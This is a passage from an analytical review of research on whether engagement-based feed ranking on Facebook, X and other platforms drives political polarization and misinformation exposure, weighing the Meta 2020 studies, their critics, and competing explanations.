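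According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared this to about three years of change in the United States. That is consistent with the decline in how warmly Americans rate the other side, which has averaged roughly 0.6 degrees a year since the 1970s. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people dislike their opponents more, and that changing the ranking is enough to cause this. Ten days is too short to establish whether the effect lasts or builds up. The researchers also chose how much hostile content participants saw, so the result doesn't measure how much hostility X's own algorithm adds compared with a chronological feed.

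A longer test during the same campaign supports the same conclusion. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on three platforms for six months. The alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarization.

Feeds may also change what people believe about others. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky in 2024. The 2,000 American partisans in it each received a feed ranked by engagement, a reverse-chronological feed or one that gave less weight to users with extreme politics. The researchers argue that engagement ranking distorts people's idea of how others talk about politics and leads them to overestimate partisan hostility. That fits Nyhan's remark that platforms display the least representative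 partisans, but it also suggests how feeds could polarize people, since those who overestimate how much their opponents hate them may well come to dislike those opponents more.

### The dispute over the Meta studies

AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* complained that Meta and some headline writers had presented the first results as evidence that Meta's algorithms do not harm democracy. In a 2024 letter in Science, which had published the chronological-feed paper, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to reduce the flow of falsehoods and inflammatory posts. These measures changed the ranked feed that served as the comparison. UTS reports an estimate that they cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24 percent.

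The emergency measures matter most for interpreting the chronological-feed experiment's findings on exposure. Participants with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces such content. But for part of the experiment, the comparison group's feed contained unusually little of it, so the gap may reflect the emergency measures more than the algorithm's normal effect. Bagchi and colleagues cite the Nature Perspective as an example of how others had read the result, as a sign that algorithms have little effect on exposure to problematic content. Their criticism weakens Nyhan's case on that point.

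Science also ran an editorial, "Context matters in social media", which said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original authors replied that they had always compared their results with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, Courthouse News reports. They stood by their conclusions and added that their paper had acknowledged that changes to the algorithm might affect the interpretation. Meta said it had been open about the measures.

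The reply is fair about the attitude results, because the criticism does not show that a chronological feed would have changed anyone's politics in a normal month. But the criticism does mean that we cannot use the experiment to learn what Facebook's usual ranking does. The problem is probably less serious for Nyhan's like-minded sources experiment, because both groups kept a ranked feed and the emergency measures should have affected both. Those measures may still have removed some of the content most likely to polarize people.

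Other critics worry about Meta's role in the research. The 2026 study of untrustworthy sources has 30 authors, 12 of whom are current or former Meta employees, and the researchers relied on Meta's software to classify users and content. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model. But the academics negotiated substantial safeguards. They registered their analysis plans before they had the data, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Outside researchers can apply to re-analyze the data through an archive at the University of Michigan.

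Meta did not pay any of the academics for taking part, and Nyhan's 2019 award from Facebook was for a separate project. The safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unwelcome result. But they could not stop the company from changing its platform during an experiment, and Meta still decides whether to allow such experiments again.

Because they worked independently, Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. About 85 percent said they had done so most or all of the time.

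### How the results could fit together

Nyhan and his co-authors changed whose posts people saw but barely changed how much hostility they saw. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile political posts, so it is not surprising that their experiment changed how people felt about the other party and Nyhan's did not. Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds on X, and the chronological feed can also contain plenty of partisan hostility.

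The platforms also differ. About half of the posts in the X feeds Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The two teams classified posts differently, but the gap is large enough that a change in ranking affects far more political content on X. Elon Musk had also bought X in 2022, and the fact that its algorithm favors conservative posts is weak evidence about the one Meta ran in 2020.

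The timing of an experiment and the outcome it measures probably matter too. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, most people have heard the arguments many times and know which side they support. By contrast, Gauthier and colleagues asked in the summer of 2023 about recent events such as the investigations into Trump, on which opinions may have been less settled. Their participants' feelings about the parties, which people form over many years, did not change.

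The results on affective polarization may also conflict less than they seem to. By the benchmark that Allcott and colleagues cite, affective polarization grows by about 0.06 standard deviations in three years. The weighted estimates in Nyhan's experiment cannot rule out an effect that small, and it lies at the very edge of the confidence interval for leaving Facebook. The comparison is rough because the measures are not identical, but the Meta experiments do not exclude an effect like the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

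Of the differences between the studies, the direction of the change is the hardest to assess. The Meta experiments took something away from existing users and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off, but they did find one when they switched it on, and they call for similar tests on other platforms. Nyhan and colleagues want longer experiments and experiments with new users, whose friends, pages and groups do not yet reflect years of ranked feeds.

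## What feeds promote and the critics' wider case

Nyhan infers audience demand from what people do, such as subscribing to a channel or following a link. Ranking algorithms also rely on behaviour, and count a click or a reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same. When researchers ask users what they want, the answers often differ from what their behaviour suggests.

### What people click on and what they say they want

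For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about each side.

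The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The political tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the author's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

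This is a problem for one inference in the Perspective. Budak and colleagues reason that algorithms typically show people content they have chosen to follow or shown interest in, so exposure "may reflect people's preferences more than they shape them". But people can show interest in content they don't want to see. A woman who loathes a senator may reply furiously whenever he appears in her feed, and the algorithm will count each reply as interest, even though her replies are a poor measure of what she wants to read.

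Following an account is a more deliberate choice, and the evidence on it favors Nyhan. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants described their own values, and a language model labelled the values expressed in their feeds' posts, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed. Among those posts, the correlation between people's values and the values the ranking algorithm amplified was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to promote the values they cared about less.

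The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the cause. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to barely matched them, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so Democrats who argue with posts they dislike may be causing it to show them more such posts.

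The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had values data for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, or about 65 of the 961. The researchers say others still need to test the explanation causally. The study also provides little evidence about hostility. Bonk (2026), in *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*, reported it for Engadget as a finding about ragebait, but a post can praise tradition without attacking anyone.

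Other studies also find that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feeds should favor, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the news that draws engagement from the news an ideal feed would put first. But the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 44 to 38 percent, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, while Americans as a whole prefer chronological feeds by 46 to 26 percent.

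Nyhan could also cite a third feed, which Milli and colleagues built from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side. Some of the demand for partisan hostility is therefore deliberate, and a platform that gave people what they asked for might leave them just as polarized.

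That test chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without filling up with like-minded posts.

The study is good evidence that engagement ranking on Twitter showed users more hostile political content than their choice of accounts alone would have. It is weaker evidence about polarization, because participants reported their feelings right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within the hour. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and people may overstate to researchers how much they want edifying material.

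### How ranking could change what people post

Clementson, who teaches journalism at the University of Georgia, objects to studies of individual readers because he sees engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages with a larger audience, the people who post adapt, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He therefore thinks ranking poses a serious risk to public information even if feed experiments find mixed effects on readers.

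Imagine a state legislator who posts twice a day, once about a local matter such as a bridge repair and once to mock the other party. The mockery draws more replies, so the algorithm shows it to ten times as many people. She notices and stops posting about local matters. Her colleagues and a local news site see her numbers and copy her. Suppose hostile posts rise from 10 to 30 percent of what politicians and news sites in the state publish, and the ranked feed promotes them further, so they make up 40 percent of what its readers see.

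Suppose researchers now give half the volunteers a chronological feed. Hostile posts make up 30 percent of what those volunteers see and 40 percent of what the others see, so the experiment measures the effect of a ten-point difference. But if the platform had never ranked by engagement, the share would have been 10 percent for everyone. Ranking has added 30 points, but 20 of them appear in both groups' feeds and cancel out of the comparison. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community, including the people who post, and wait for them to adjust. Few people outside the companies could run such an experiment.

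Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. If users have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the newest tweets from followed accounts already reflect that, and the comparison understates the effect of ranking.

Researchers have measured some of the steps in this argument. Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's algorithm favored hostile posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents draw more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. They describe the result as correlational and say the algorithms' role is unclear. Piccardi and colleagues showed that seeing more hostile posts makes people colder toward the other party, at least for a while.

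None of these studies measured whether, or how much, ranking changed what politicians and journalists post. Such an effect is plausible because people who post for a living track how their posts perform, but politicians had learned to benefit from outrage on talk radio and cable news long before Facebook ranked posts. Clementson's argument is also about the supply of misinformation, and extending it to partisan hostility is reasonable but requires separate evidence.

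Budak and colleagues concede the possibility in one sentence of their Perspective, writing that as more people get their news from social media, news producers could "theoretically" change their behaviour, for example by publishing more sensational or hyper-partisan content. This matters a good deal to Nyhan's position because he puts much of the blame on political elites. If ranking rewards politicians for their nastiest posts, his explanation partly overlaps with the one that blames algorithms.

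### Replies to the Nature Perspective

On the same day as the Perspective, Nature published an opposing comment by Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. They defend researchers who combat falsehoods against critics who have called them unelected arbiters of truth, and argue that concern about election misinformation is justified because false information can increase polarization and undermine trust in elections. That October, three of the group, van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky, wrote in *Misinformation is a threat to society* (2024) that misinformation has clear and measurable effects. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) dispute two arguments for playing down the problem: that misinformation is rare and that it has no causal influence on important outcomes.

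David Rothschild, the Microsoft economist who co-wrote the Perspective, responded in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*. He did not think the Nature comment was necessarily wrong, but he couldn't see whom it was arguing against and thought the two sides were talking past each other. He said he and his co-authors want to fight misinformation where it is concentrated, not trivialize it. He thinks blaming algorithms offers a simple remedy and lets people avoid the harder fact that some of the public wants racist and violent material and found it in books, films and radio before social media existed.

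Rothschild is right that the two pieces mostly address different questions. Ecker and colleagues argue that false information can polarize people, which may be true even if most Americans see too little of it to be polarized by it. Nyhan and others ran an experiment that cut content from untrustworthy sources, and the results suggest that most Facebook users in 2020 saw too little of it to matter much. Rothschild's history of the demand for false information doesn't show how much social media adds to that demand. He grants that new channels change how easily such material spreads, and that could increase both its audience and its effects.

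Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how people define misinformation. Jennifer Allen and David Rand compared the two Nature pieces in a Scientific American article, *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*. They write that invented stories from disreputable sites are rare and that study after study finds they have little effect on politics. Misinformation is common and powerful, they say, if the term covers anything that leaves people misinformed, including misleading headlines in respectable newspapers and false statements by Donald Trump in televised debates. Nyhan rejects the broad definition. In an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, he objected to calling an accurate Chicago Tribune story misinformation and complained that people want to "sweep up everything into this term".

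He has a point, since fact-checkers have little use for a word that covers both a hoax and a badly framed true story. But the narrow definition makes the finding that exposure is low less reassuring.

The extremism researcher J.M. Berger (2024) attacked the Perspective on different grounds. He wrote that it refutes "three very specific claims" that few people hold as universal truths, and that commentators then took it to mean that political lies are a smaller problem than they had feared. He was angriest at the newsletter Platformer, which had announced that the misinformation panic might be over. He agreed that some of the Perspective's criticisms of press coverage were fair.

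The claims are less marginal than Berger suggests. Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, many times higher than any measurement they review. Berger's complaint about how others used the paper is fairer, because false content could still do a lot of harm even if the average person sees little of it. Rothschild himself, in the University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, accepted that misinformation can have a large impact even when it is rare. Nyhan likewise thinks a small minority can do great damage.

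Berger also objects that the Perspective treats politicians and television as sources of falsehood, when they may also be its most important consumers. If a cable host reads a false post on the air, a tracking study records one view of the post and misses the million people who heard it on television. He thinks this happened with vaccines, where falsehoods spread online first and politicians and broadcasters followed. But he accepts that politicians and television were the biggest factor in the claim that the 2020 election was stolen.

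This is a gap in the exposure figures, and nobody has measured its size. It is weaker evidence against ranking algorithms, because a host may find the post through a friend, an aide or a list of accounts the host chose to follow.

In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) argue that the dispute puts researchers under pressure to prove or disprove that misinformation changes opinion in general, and that the answers help politicians who blame misinformation for everything or dismiss it as an invention of their rivals. They would rather ask when and how it affects particular communities. They also complain that Budak and colleagues found low exposure by measuring only false claims from clickbait sites. That is not quite accurate, because Budak and colleagues review many studies, including some of extremist YouTube channels and Russian trolls. But most of those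 studies do leave out hyperpartisan stories from established outlets, which Pasquetto and colleagues consider more likely to polarize people.

They are closer to Nyhan than to his critics on algorithms. They call algorithms a big part of the problem but reject explanations that leave out users, who look for misinformation, share it and sometimes deliberately train the algorithm to serve them. They add that misinformation also spreads through encrypted chat apps, where no algorithm ranks the messages.

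Pasquetto and colleagues share the Perspective's concern about how little of the research comes from outside the West. Budak and colleagues give several reasons to expect more harm there, including a shortage of reliable news outlets, government limits on the press, and Facebook's subsidized internet access, which may leave some users with few other sources. In 2021 Facebook offered its site in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. However, the one experiment Budak and colleagues cite from such a setting doesn't fit the simplest version of this worry, because people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who left Facebook came to think less well of members of other groups. Almost all the evidence on Nyhan's claims comes from the United States, so it can't show whether he would be right about India or Ethiopia.

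### Polarization without engagement ranking

Nyhan's doubts about algorithms have some support from scholars who reached them by a different argument. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked whether Americans' beliefs would have polarized if Facebook, Twitter and other platforms had never adopted engagement-maximizing algorithms after about 2012. Farrell (2024) says in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* that those beliefs plausibly would have polarized anyway.

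The argument begins with motivated reasoning, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they want to believe. A man who thinks an election was stolen searches the web for proof, finds a page that offers some, and links to it from his blog or social media account. Simple search engines treat links as a sign of quality, so each link makes the page easier to find for the next believer, who links to it too. In Shalizi's mathematical model, this loop produces a few vast communities with mutually reinforcing beliefs, surrounded by many small ones. Farrell argues that before the internet, people with odd beliefs had trouble finding each other, and their ideas varied so much that they partly cancelled out.

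The model shows that polarization could arise without engagement ranking, but Farrell says it does not show that ranking contributed nothing. Its results also depend on its assumptions about how people search and link. Farrell accepts that the framework is "severely empirically limited". The model concerns divided beliefs, while the main American trend is growing dislike of the other party.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument supports only part of Nyhan's case. They play down engagement algorithms, but they blame search and social media for letting mistaken beliefs spread on a scale that was once difficult to reach. If they are right, Nyhan could be right that algorithms get too much of the blame and still be wrong to clear social media as a whole.

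### From followed accounts to recommendations

Nyhan told Zuckerman in 2023 that recommendations were taking up more of people's feeds. Rothschild made a similar point to Undark a year later, saying that TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts offer a very different experience from the older news feeds.

The change limits what anyone can infer from Facebook in 2020. Nyhan's experiment there reduced posts from like-minded sources, most of which users had chosen to connect with. A feed made up largely of strangers' videos has much less such content to reduce. Its users also reveal less through deliberate choices such as following, so the platform has to guess what they want from their behaviour. Milli and colleagues say that reports in December 2021 described TikTok's algorithm as predicting how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment on it. A platform that relies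 on such signals can mistake what holds people's attention for what they would choose to see.

More recommendations don't necessarily increase polarization. Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those real users watched, whereas X's ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right. The effect probably depends on what each company's algorithm promotes, which the company can change at any time.
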